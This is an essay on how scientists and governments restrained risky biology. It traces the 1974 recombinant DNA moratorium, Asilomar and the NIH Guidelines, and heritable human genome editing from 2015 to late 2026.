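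Boyer mentioned this work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting of specialists. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, the participants who had not yet left discussed them for about half an hour, then voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and publish the letter. In it, Singer and Söll warned that scientists could now join DNA from animal viruses to DNA from bacteria, and that the hybrids might have "biological activity of unpredictable nature". They asked the Academy to set up a committee but did not ask anyone to stop work.

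The Academy turned to Berg to lead the committee. Meanwhile, other scientists were asking for plasmids, and some wanted to do the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday*. His committee tried to get everybody to hold back together, rather than accept the inevitability argument and conclude that caution was pointless.

### Two types of experiment

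The committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Berg remembered one member, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. Their letter appeared in *Science* in July. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, defined the two types of experiment to put off:

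- making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to form toxins, that those strains did not already have, or that combined resistances to useful antibiotics in a way not found in nature
- linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA, which might spread the genes among bacteria in people and so raise the incidence of cancer or other diseases.

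Other recombinant work could go on, though the signers urged scientists to weigh carefully any experiment that joined animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They also asked the director of NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated, and that waiting would mean postponing or even abandoning some worthwhile science.

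Much of the request's force came from who signed it. Seven of the signers had attended the April meeting. The other four, including Boyer and Cohen, had done experiments that the letter cited as examples of what was now possible. Rivals who waited therefore did not have to fear that the people best placed to do the next experiment would do it first. The Academy's research council also endorsed the letter, which made it harder to dismiss as the opinion of a few Americans.

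Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, responded to the statement by sending hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum. In it he pledged to stop experiments of the first type, which his laboratory was already doing, and never to start the second. Ephraim Anderson, who ran a British public health laboratory, thought the statement pompous. He was also offended because *Nature* had left out a word when printing it, which made it seem to forbid research he had been doing for years.

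### A pause of seven months

Berg and Singer wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that the moratorium was "universally observed". Cook-Deegan wrote more cautiously in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, that no violations were known. Even outside the secret Soviet weapons programme, a scientist might have started work quietly and published after the pause, and it is not clear who would have noticed. Curtiss's pledge is better evidence than the lack of known breaches, because it shows a researcher giving up work in progress.

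The 1974 pause seems to have held because scientists sincerely worried about infection and didn't want their colleagues' disapproval, which was the main penalty for breaking it. Grant conditions and the prospect of a statute cannot explain much of it, because NIH had no rules on recombinant DNA to enforce in 1974 and the congressional bills came more than two years later. Scientists may have guessed that NIH would take an interest, since the letter calling for the pause asked it to. It also helped that everyone knew a meeting would review the pause within months.

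At that meeting, held at Asilomar in February 1975, agreement was already weakening. About 150 scientists attended, some 60 of them from outside the United States. On the second day Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium without the strict categories that one working group wanted to replace it with. Singer immediately asked what had changed in six months. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, feared that the group's proposals would become legislation. Lewis, the young virologist who had hesitated to share his hybrid viruses, wanted more restriction. He argued alone, in a minority report, that nobody should join animal-virus DNA to other DNA until safer carriers for it existed.

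Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, did much to break the deadlock by promoting biological containment, which means working with bacteria and viruses so weakened that they could not survive if they escaped. Adding this to ordinary laboratory precautions let scientists resume most experiments without first proving them harmless. Researchers who worked on one bacterial virus designed a safer version overnight.

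On the last day of the 1975 Asilomar conference, an overwhelming majority agreed that work should go ahead with suitable safeguards and that the pause was over. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson and Cohen, two of the eleven signers of the 1974 letter that had called for the pause. Cohen said he could not support a statement whose wording he had not seen. Because the signers were already divided, a much longer pause would have needed more than peer pressure to sustain it. The next day NIH adopted the statement as interim rules, which gave the restraint a funder's backing.

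### How the NIH Guidelines worked

NIH took another sixteen months to turn the Asilomar statement into detailed rules, which it issued in June 1976 and which were stricter than what the scientists had agreed to. The rules took effect immediately in NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, about 25,000 in all (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies later required the researchers they funded to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

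Some experiments were off limits altogether. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists six kinds:

- using DNA from the more dangerous disease agents, such as Lassa virus, or from tumour viruses of moderate risk
- deliberately copying genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin
- making a plant disease more virulent or able to attack more species
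- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
- giving microbes a drug resistance they do not acquire naturally, if it could spoil a treatment
- growing more than 10 litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, unless the NIH committee made an exception.

For all other experiments, the rules combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment, graded P1 to P4, kept organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment, graded EK1 to EK3 for work in *E. coli*, made them unlikely to survive outside it.

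| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | Extra precautions, such as not creating a fine spray |
| P3 | Laboratory air pressure lower than in the rest of the building |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that seldom settles in the human bowel |
| EK2 | A weakened system, with about one bacterium in 100 million expected to survive outside the laboratory |
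| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed feeding tests in animals |

The EK2 standard was demanding. If an accident released 1,000 bacteria that just met it, each with one chance in 100 million of surviving, the chance that any survived would be about one in 100,000. Physical barriers were meant to prevent such an accident, so the bacteria could spread only if the barriers failed and the bacteria then survived outside the laboratory.

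Suppose a university biologist in 1977 wanted to find a particular chicken gene. The usual method was a "shotgun" experiment, which meant cutting up all the chicken's DNA, putting the pieces into *E. coli* and searching the colonies for the one that carried the gene. The rules allowed shotgun experiments with bird DNA but required P3 and EK2, so the biologist needed a low-pressure laboratory and one of the few weakened systems that the NIH director had certified.

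The rules allowed less containment when researchers knew more about the DNA they were copying. If they first purified the wanted piece to at least 99% of the sample and showed that it carried no harmful genes, the work could drop one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once they had isolated a colony with the right gene, studied it thoroughly and found it free of harmful genes, P2 with EK1 was enough.

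The rules were stricter for monkey DNA, because primate tissue might carry viruses that infect people. A shotgun experiment required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. In January 1977 nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, so the experiment needed a P4 laboratory, and few existed. The rules could therefore allow work that most biologists had no way to do. The same was true of joining SV40 to a plasmid in *E. coli*, the kind of experiment Berg had shelved in 1971.

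Most of the checking happened before the experiment. A scientist applying for a grant had to estimate the hazard and name the containment. A biohazard committee at the university, later called a biosafety committee, certified that the facilities met the standard, and NIH's scientific reviewers looked at both judgements along with the rest of the proposal. They sent any disagreement they could not settle to NIH's recombinant DNA committee or its staff. The penalty for a breach was loss of the grant. Fredrickson also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment, which would add a weak journal norm and make a breach easier to spot in print.

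### How well the rules held in universities

Cook-Deegan counted two known violations of the Guidelines in federally funded research and an unfounded accusation against a Harvard professor.

The first violation happened at the University of California, San Francisco, early in 1977. Two postdoctoral researchers, one of whom was racing to clone the insulin gene, used a new plasmid that NIH's committee had provisionally approved but NIH's director had not yet certified. They had heard about the approval by telephone and apparently thought it allowed them to use the plasmid. Axel Ullrich, who had cloned the insulin gene, destroyed the bacteria in March and repeated the work with a certified plasmid.

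Cook-Deegan describes the breach as inadvertent at first, but gives two dates for when the laboratory learned of it. By one account, Ullrich had known since a meeting on 4 February that the plasmid was not certified, almost a month before confirming that the experiment had worked. A reporter for *Science* broke the story that September, and the Senate held hearings. The university and NIH investigated but took no further action. The plasmid proved safer than the permitted alternatives, so the breach endangered nobody, but because nobody was penalized, the case did little to warn others.

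In December 1977, NIH withheld recombinant DNA funds from Charles Thomas at Harvard because his laboratory lacked the required certification (Dahl, 1977, *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor Who Filed Late Form*). The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, had discovered through a freedom of information request that no agreement covering the experiments was on file. Investigators later found that the laboratory had followed the rules throughout and blamed NIH, Harvard and Thomas for the confusion, but the funds were on hold for five months.

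Thomas thought the dangers were imaginary and said so, but his colleagues agreed that he followed the rules. Conscience cannot explain why someone with that opinion did so. He may have cared about his reputation, but his grants were also plainly at risk, and NIH had shown that it would stop funding over missing paperwork.

NIH had outside scientists sign agreements before they received viruses like Lewis's. Fredrickson notes that a number of them failed to keep these specific promises to a colleague. This counts against the claim that professional obligation alone would have been enough to make scientists follow the Guidelines.

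### What Martin Cline lost

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), committed the most serious breach. In July 1980 he tried to treat two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and the other in Italy. He removed bone marrow cells, exposed them to DNA carrying working genes and put them back. The change would not have passed to the patients' children. UCLA's committee on human experiments had been considering a similar proposal for over a year, and Cline went ahead before it rejected the proposal.

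Cline had told the Israeli reviewers that he would not use recombinant DNA, and then used it. An NIH scientist heard rumours circulating among specialists and alerted a colleague, who telephoned Cline. Cline denied doing the experiments. The *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October.

*UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), the Departmental Appeals Board's ruling on Cline's appeal, describes the penalty. NIH withheld the continuation of one grant, worth $162,283, and attached conditions to all the others. Cline needed NIH's prior approval for any new research on human subjects and any recombinant DNA work that the Guidelines covered. Reviewers of his future applications would receive the report on what he had done. The Board upheld NIH's decision in August 1982. Cook-Deegan writes that NIH terminated several of Cline's grants, but the ruling is closer to the event and more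 precise.

The grant Cline lost paid for gene transfer in mice, and his application for it had not proposed human experiments or recombinant DNA. NIH was therefore punishing a breach in one project by stopping another. Cline had paid for the treatments partly with university money, but NIH could still penalize him because the rules covered all recombinant research at any institution with NIH support.

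Losing his standing probably hurt Cline more than losing $162,283. He resigned as head of his department, and Cook-Deegan thought that nearly all molecular biologists would still recognise his name more than fifteen years later. The case is only partly an example of self-governance, because Cline had also broken federal regulations on human subjects, which unlike the Guidelines were law. Cook-Deegan considers that the graver offence. The prospect of these penalties had not deterred Cline. He stood to be the first to treat a patient with gene therapy, and he may have thought that NIH was unlikely to hear of experiments overseas.

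### Cambridge, Congress and the fear of a statute

Public alarm grew only after Asilomar. In July 1976, as Harvard planned new laboratories, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA work. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to know who was in charge of such research. After a bitter debate, the council lifted the moratorium early in 1977 and passed an ordinance that applied the NIH rules to every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded the work. Several other local governments also imposed moratoria. The National Library of Medicine's statement that no federal or local controls became law in the 1970s is therefore correct only for federal controls.

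The ordinance also bound laboratories without federal grants, which NIH could not do. But the city left the technical standards to NIH.

In March 1977 protesters interrupted a meeting at the National Academy of Sciences by singing "We shall not be cloned". Members of Congress had introduced two bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. According to Cook-Deegan, people assumed that some law would pass and argued only about its contents. Fredrickson tried to keep oversight flexible and leave as much of it as possible to universities. He told scientists who disliked the NIH committee that they would like Congress's plans less.

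The threat of legislation gave biologists a shared reason to police themselves, because one scandal could have led to a law binding all of them. Cook-Deegan writes that they obeyed the rules at first out of concern about infection, and soon also because they saw that a breach could damage public trust and endanger the whole field. He suspects that Congress might have legislated if the San Francisco violation had become public in the spring of 1977 instead of the autumn.

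The bills stalled for several reasons. NIH added non-scientists to its committee, and experts came to think that an accidental epidemic was very unlikely. The first cloned mammalian genes drew attention to medical benefits. Scientists also lobbied hard, led by Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology. Self-governance here included campaigning against outside regulation. The campaign succeeded partly because researchers could point to rules that were already working, which was more persuasive than promising to restrain themselves.

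### Why NIH relaxed the rules

The Guidelines deliberately set containment high because estimates of the hazards were guesswork, and said that it would be lowered only when evidence justified the change. But the rules forbade or made impractical some of the experiments that would have revealed the most about the hazards.

At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, scientists concluded that the K-12 strain would not become a dangerous gut pathogen. Others showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature, so some of the gene combinations that had worried people were less novel than they looked. Tests also showed that the new weakened strains were very safe.

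The first substantial relaxation of the rules still did not come until the end of 1978. In a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH committee, blames the design of the 1976 rules. They set out no clear procedure for revision, so a proposal to change them could look like an attempt to break them. An activist health secretary and the bills in Congress may have added to the delay. By early 1979 even Singer, one of the first to urge caution, was complaining that the rules were not being loosened quickly enough. Soon some of the Asilomar organisers wanted to turn what remained of them into a voluntary code. NIH kept its committee but cut the requirements rapidly, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

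Walters estimates that Asilomar and the rules set the research back by two or three years at most. Biologists put off a small part of it for seven months, did the rest under supervision, and removed most of the supervision when the danger proved slight. Berg and Singer report that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught them. Pollack and Cobb know of only one case since the 1974 pause in which scientists decided to hold back from potentially dangerous experiments, a 60-day halt by 40 virologists after two laboratories had made bird flu more transmissible in 2011.

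### Without the letter, or without the money

If Berg's committee had not published its letter, somebody would probably have joined tumour-virus DNA to a plasmid in 1974. Scientists were already asking for the materials, and nothing prohibited the work. Judging by what biologists have learned since, the experiment would most likely have been harmless, but they could not have known that at the time.

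Given how many people were worried by 1973, rules would probably have come eventually without the letter, but they might well have come later and been written by different people. Britain set up an official working party in response to the letter, and the letter had asked NIH to set up its committee. Without the letter, most officials might have first heard of the subject from a newspaper story about an experiment already done, and legislators would then have had less reason to trust scientists with the rules. This is conjecture, but Pollack's unsent letter of 1971 suggests that a timely warning was not inevitable. Watson signed the later letter that did prompt action, and the other signers were too eminent for him to punish.

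It is harder to say what would have happened if NIH had issued the same rules without making them a condition of funding. Scientists had observed the moratorium without the threat of a financial penalty, but it was short and narrow. The Guidelines lasted for years, made universities pay for new laboratories and covered many experiments that researchers had come to think harmless. Some companies complied voluntarily, which suggests that grant money was not the only reason to obey. But the broken virus agreements, and the impatience at Asilomar after only seven months, suggest that some scientists would have broken a purely voluntary code. Cook-Deegan thinks that scientists would have broken even the actual rules more often if those rules had been more burdensome or less flexible.

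Most university biologists who wanted to clone genes in 1976 had no private alternative to federal grants, unlike scientists who did research on human embryos. For most of the period from the mid-1970s to 1997, the US government did not fund studies of in vitro fertilisation. Scientists with federal grants largely respected the ban, but the research continued at private centres that could pay for it with patients' fees and donations. The government had no grants to withhold from these centres, so it lost its most direct means of influencing their work and even of finding out what they were doing.

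## What has held back heritable genome editing since 2015

Anyone who wants to alter a future child's genes needs a fertility clinic, and private clinics do not depend on government grants. CRISPR has made the editing itself much easier. A short piece of RNA guides a cutting protein to the matching stretch of DNA. The cell then repairs the cut, either imprecisely, which often disables the gene, or by copying a template the researcher supplies. By March 2015 researchers had edited the embryos of mice and monkeys, and biologists expected papers on human embryos soon.

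The only publicly known genome-edited children are three born in China in 2018 and 2019 through the work of one scientist, He Jiankui. Statements, journals, funders and laws all discouraged anyone else from trying. But few patients needed the procedure, so it is hard to say how much any of them achieved.

### Two appeals in March 2015

Biologists made two different public appeals that month. In *Don't edit the human germ line*, Lanphier, Urnov and colleagues (2015) asked scientists to agree not to modify human reproductive cells, even in the laboratory, and suggested a voluntary moratorium. They feared that an edit would change only some of an embryo's cells, or cut the genome in the wrong places. A laboratory can check only a few of the embryo's cells, so scientists might not know the result until after the birth.

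They also worried that a public outcry over embryo editing would hold back treatments based on their own work. All of them worked on editing somatic cells, whose DNA a patient does not pass on, and Urnov's employer, Sangamo BioSciences, already had such a treatment in trials. A company in that position lost little by not editing embryos, and it protected its main business.

In *A Prudent Path Forward* (2015), Baltimore, Berg and colleagues, some of them veterans of Asilomar, asked for less. They wanted to "strongly discourage" attempts to make edited children, even in countries with lax rules, while a wider discussion took place. But they encouraged laboratory research, because nobody could judge the risks without it, and they did not use the word "moratorium".

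Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu, in *Germ-line editing*, called the reasoning behind the stricter appeal "seriously flawed". Many technologies, including in vitro fertilisation (IVF), had unpredictable effects on future generations when they were new. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* reports that academics remained divided over editing embryos in the laboratory but generally condemned using edited embryos to make children. Peers could therefore enforce a norm against starting pregnancies with edited embryos, but not one against laboratory experiments.

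That December the American, British and Chinese academies of science held an international summit in Washington, chaired by Baltimore. The organisers concluded in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. Laboratory work could continue as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. The organisers set no penalty for breaching these limits and did not explain how anyone would establish that society agreed.

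### The paper that *Science* and *Nature* turned down

*CRISPR/Cas9-mediated gene editing in human tripronuclear zygotes* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) described the first use of CRISPR in human embryos. The team, led by Junjiu Huang at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, used eggs fertilised by two sperm, which cannot develop into a child. They tried to repair the gene behind beta-thalassaemia, a form of the blood disease that Martin Cline had tried to treat in 1980. They injected 86 embryos and tested 54 of the survivors. CRISPR had cut the right gene in 28 of these, but only four contained the intended repair, and the team also found many unintended mutations.

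Huang reportedly said that *Science* and *Nature* had rejected the paper partly on ethical grounds, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that opposes heritable editing. The paper appeared instead in *Protein & Cell*, a journal that PBS's *Scientists Genetically Modify Human Embryos* called little known.

The paper was published despite the refusals, and Huang's career continued. By the end of the year *Nature* had named him one of ten people who mattered in 2015. *The rising young scientist stars in China*, a later tribute, praises him for publishing despite "unfair challenges". The refusals did not discourage other laboratories either. Reardon (2015), in *Chinese Scientists Genetically Modify Human Embryos*, cited a source who knew of at least four Chinese groups pursuing such work, and in 2017 *Nature* itself published embryo-editing experiments from the United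 States and Britain.

The editors were enforcing a rule the field had not agreed on. Baltimore, for example, thought the Guangzhou paper showed "a responsible way to move forward". The episode is better evidence that a journal norm needs the field's agreement than that journals are powerless.

### What NIH would not pay for

Ten days after the paper appeared, NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that the agency would not fund any use of gene editing in human embryos. He wrote in the NIH (2015) statement that altering the human germline for clinical purposes was "viewed almost universally as a line that should not be crossed". NIH now includes this refusal among the conditions in its *Human Embryo Research and Cloning Ban*.

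This resembles the funding condition that made university biologists follow the NIH Guidelines in the 1970s, but it changed much less because restrictions were already in place. Since 1996, the Dickey-Wicker amendment, a clause in federal spending laws, had barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. According to Scientific American's *Ban DNA Editing Human Embryos, NIH Says*, NIH thought the wording would probably cover even embryos that could not develop, like those in Guangzhou. Under the Guidelines, NIH's recombinant DNA committee also would not "at present entertain" proposals to alter the germline.

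NIH's refusal did not affect researchers with other sources of money. Hank Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford, told *Scientific American* that in some American states they could continue with private funding. The experiments from an Oregon laboratory that *Nature* published in 2017 did not use federal grants. NIH's policy probably slowed the technique's development by keeping many university laboratories out. That may have indirectly delayed the birth of edited babies, because the technique was easier to condemn while it was still unsafe.

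### Laws older than the technique

Many of the laws against heritable editing predate CRISPR, so they cannot be a result of the 2015 appeals. Lanphier and Urnov's group noted that some countries had discouraged or prohibited such research a decade before 2009, when scientists first showed in rats that germline modification was feasible. By 2015, 15 of 22 western European nations prohibited germline modification. The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on biomedicine that opened for signature in 1997, forbids any intervention that aims to change the genome of a person's descendants. About thirty countries have ratified it. Britain and Germany have not, but they ban the practice under their own laws.

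The fullest count comes from a 2020 survey of 106 countries by the philosopher Françoise Baylis and three colleagues. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, by one of those colleagues, reports that 75 of the countries prohibited heritable editing, 70 outright and five with possible exceptions. None of the 106 permitted it. Some of the prohibitions are guidelines or treaty obligations rather than statutes, which is partly why earlier counts of national legislation found only about 30.

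Policies on laboratory work were far looser. The Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* reports that 23 countries prohibited editing embryos for research, 11 explicitly permitted it, six had unclear policies and 56 had none. Law and professional opinion thus both treated editing embryos in the laboratory differently from using them to start a pregnancy.

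In the United States, the main barrier is a rider, a provision that Congress attaches to a spending law. The rider bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any application that involves a human embryo with a heritable modification, as ASGCT's *NIH’s Collins Calls for Germline Gene Editing Moratorium at Policy Summit* explains. Nobody may test a new biological product in people without an application in effect at the FDA, so no trial can lawfully begin. Unlike NIH's refusal, the rider also affects privately funded clinics. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, traces the wording to Robert Aderholt, a Republican congressman from Alabama, and a spending bill for 2015–2016. Scientists did not write the rider, and it lapses unless Congress renews it.

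Mitochondrial replacement shows the limits of national law when patients want a procedure and many doctors think it defensible. The technique replaces a small, separate part of an egg's or embryo's DNA with a donor's to prevent inherited disease. Britain legalised it in 2015 after public consultation. American regulators had not approved it, so a New York fertility doctor performed it in Mexico, and a boy was born in 2016. No reputable clinic is known to have gone abroad to edit an embryo's genes. Professional disapproval is plausibly part of the reason, though the two techniques also differ in safety and demand.

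### The edited twins

He Jiankui, a US-trained biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV. He edited their embryos to disable *CCR5*, the gene for a receptor that the virus uses to enter cells. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child the next year.

*New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019) reported that at least half a dozen scientists had known that the Shenzhen group planned to implant edited embryos, or had already done so, but kept this confidential at the group leader's request. *Stat News* later reported that an American scientist had played a more active part in the project than people first thought, according to the references in *Human Gene Editing*.

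Some of those who knew about the Shenzhen experiment had objected in private. A private objection had been enough in 1971, when Pollack telephoned Berg, but Berg cared what his colleagues thought and was unsure of his own case. In 1980 an NIH scientist passed on a rumour about Cline to a colleague at an agency that could investigate and withdraw grants. A scientist in California who was uneasy about Shenzhen in 2018 had no obvious equivalent to call. The organisers of the 2015 summit had asked for an international forum but had not asked anyone to report a breach.

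The other restraints failed for different reasons. Chinese investigators announced in January 2019 that the project's leader had raised the money himself and that someone had forged the ethical approval. No outside funder could therefore refuse the work or notice that something was wrong. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited using edited embryos for reproduction but set no clear criminal penalty. Anyone considering the work could have expected a light penalty and great fame for being first.

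Journals could act only after the twins were born. The Shenzhen group submitted its account to *Nature* and later to the medical journal *JAMA*, and neither published it. This denied the group some of the credit it wanted, but the hope of publishing may have encouraged the experiment. Journals have influence over scientists because scientists want credit for being first, and that credit also rewards the first person to break a taboo.

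A journalist exposed the scientist on 25 November 2018, when *MIT Technology Review* reported on documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials. The scientist, who had evidently been preparing to announce the births himself, then released videos announcing them. Three days later, he defended the work at the second international summit in Hong Kong.

### Punishment by peers and by the state

The summit's organisers condemned the work at once. Their *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (National Academies, 2018) criticised its inadequate medical reason, poor design, failure to protect its subjects, and lack of transparency. The medical reason was weak because the parents had other ways to avoid passing on HIV. The edit could also do harm. *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, 2019) cites reports that losing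 *CCR5* substantially increases the risk of complications and death from influenza and West Nile virus.

The university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. Two collaborators received shorter sentences. The charge was practising medicine illegally, because China had no specific crime of making edited babies. China added one in an amendment to its criminal law that took effect in 2021.

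These penalties were very unequal. His colleagues' disapproval did not stop him from setting up another laboratory after his release in 2022. He had been imprisoned under a general law that few people would have expected to be used against an embryo researcher, so the sentence may have deterred others more than any rule had deterred him.

Events in Russia are consistent with that. In 2019 the geneticist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to implant edited embryos, but said he would seek official approval. Russia's health ministry called such work premature, and no known births followed. Rebrikov knew that his peers had condemned the Chinese births and was ready to go ahead anyway, so the need for permission probably mattered more to him than their opinion.

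Some outsiders thought self-governance had already been damaged. Campaigners recalled in a *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018) that the organisers of the first summit had meant to reassure the public that "the scientific community could regulate itself".

### The argument over the word "moratorium"

The 2018 summit's organisers still called any clinical use irresponsible but thought it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards trials. Their conditions for one day accepting heritable editing included independent oversight, a compelling medical need, a lack of reasonable alternatives and long-term follow-up. They asked for "attention to societal effects" but no longer for broad societal consensus.

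Eric Lander, then head of the Broad Institute, a genomics centre in Massachusetts, had helped organise the 2015 summit. In March 2019 he and 17 others, including Berg and the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called for a global moratorium on clinical uses of heritable genome editing. They wanted governments to pledge publicly to ban such uses for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave notice, perhaps two years, consulted other countries, justified the use openly and judged that its society broadly agreed. Scientists and clinics would promise to report any unsanctioned attempt they heard about, which might have revealed the Shenzhen project sooner.

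The group rejected a binding treaty as too rigid. Lander accepted that nobody could jail a country for breaking its pledge, but told Cohen, "You can enforce by international opprobrium."

Collins supported the call. Baltimore saw no need for it, which put him at odds with a fellow organiser of Asilomar. He agreed that heritable editing was neither safe nor medically justified, but had earlier called such a ban "draconian". Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, thought national laws already amounted to a ban, and worried that a formal moratorium could cost researchers funding. Jin-Soo Kim of Seoul National University thought that investigating and punishing the Chinese case would deter people better than a moratorium. Doudna also declined to sign. According to Scientific American, she thought the time for a moratorium had passed and wanted international requirements with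 consequences for those who broke them.

None of these people wanted anyone to make an edited baby in 2019. They disagreed about whether to call the halt a moratorium, who should enforce it and what would end it. They agreed on enough for colleagues to condemn a breach. But no group of governments made the five-year pledge that Lander's group had proposed, which would have expired in 2024.

A World Health Organization committee proposed a register of genome-editing studies, The Transmitter reported. Journals would refuse to publish unregistered work, and funders would require their grantees to register. This might expose a project before a baby was born, but only if the researchers were honest or someone else reported them. The Shenzhen group had put its trial on a register, but it did so late and with forged approval.

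At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) lists reasonable safety and efficacy, legal approval and rigorous oversight as minimum conditions. The organisers noted that societal discussion was unfinished, but did not restore consensus as a condition. Scientists had gradually shifted towards conditions that experts and regulators could satisfy, as critics such as Hurlbut and Jasanoff had feared. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Calling for "More than a Moratorium" on Human Germline Modification* reports that they argued in 2015 that such decisions should not be left to "elite and invisible experts".

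The strictest demand since 2015 came from the organisations closest to the industry. In *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two professional societies asked for stronger national and international bans. They also wanted to deny academic and financial rewards to anyone who pursued unsanctioned heritable editing, and to restrict the equipment and materials it needs. The alliance represents more than 400 organisations, many of them companies that develop treatments for patients already born, and some of its members had joined Lanphier's appeal ten years earlier. As BioNews's *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out, the call has no legal force and is meant to guide legislatures, so the organisations were asking governments for enforcement they could not supply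 themselves.

### How little the restraint cost

Most couples at risk of passing on a severe genetic disease do not need editing. They can use IVF, test the embryos and transfer an unaffected one. If both parents carry one copy of a recessive mutation, meaning one that causes disease only when a child inherits two copies, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of being affected. With *n* embryos to test, the chance that all of them are affected is

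(1/4)ⁿ.

The chance that every embryo is affected is about 1.6% with three embryos and about 0.1% with five. If one parent has a single copy of a dominant mutation, where one copy is enough to cause disease, each embryo has a one in two chance of being affected, and all five would be affected about 3% of the time. Couples can also try again, though IVF often fails. Lander's group put the chance of a successful pregnancy per embryo transfer at about 30% for women under 35 and below 10% for those over 40.

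Couples can use embryo testing to avoid passing on a genetic disease unless every embryo would be affected, which happens if both parents have the same recessive disease or one parent has two copies of a dominant mutation. Lander and colleagues called such couples exceedingly rare, and thought they might represent the strongest case for editing. Everyone else loses little when a clinic refuses to edit embryos. The larger potential market is in enhancement, such as stronger muscles or better memory, but scientists do not know how to achieve this safely, and much of the public finds it repugnant.

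That repugnance makes it hard to compare the effects of these measures, because it helps explain why legislators passed bans before the technique existed, why NIH refused to fund the work and why scientists were willing to sign statements. The statements may have contributed to the restraint or just recorded what most people already believed.

The evidence still allows a rough ranking. Journals explain very little, because they acted after the event and disagreed about laboratory work. NIH's refusal mostly repeated older restrictions. Law probably explains more, especially for established clinics that could lose their licences. Its effect has probably grown since China showed that an offender could go to prison. But law cannot be the whole explanation, because the three known births took place in a country that prohibited them. There were no known births in the 31 countries, out of 106 in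 the 2020 survey, that had no clear prohibition, though many of those countries may have lacked the expertise or an interested clinic.

Professional disapproval probably matters most to scientists with reputations and other projects to protect. It also helped define a breach clearly enough for the summit's organisers to condemn one within days. It did not stop a scientist who expected colleagues to admire the result, and it is hard to say how well it would have worked if thousands of patients had been asking for the procedure. Biologists have refrained from heritable editing for longer than they refrained from any recombinant DNA experiment, but most of them did not want to do it and could not yet do it well.

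### Where matters stood in late 2026

The technique has improved. In June 2026 The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* reported that researchers had used base editing in human embryos. This newer method changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, and has often worked better than earlier forms of CRISPR. Laboratories in Britain are working on it too, according to KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*, which adds that patients cured by editing their somatic cells can still pass their mutations to their children. As more people with severe inherited diseases live long enough to start families, couples whom embryo testing cannot help may become less rare.

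Some of the arguments for waiting are weaker than they were in 2015. Lander's group had warned that edits could spread permanently through the population. In *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that emerging ways of reversing an edit undermine the traditional case for prohibition. Letting descendants undo an edit would answer the objection about permanence, but it would not help a child already harmed by a faulty edit.

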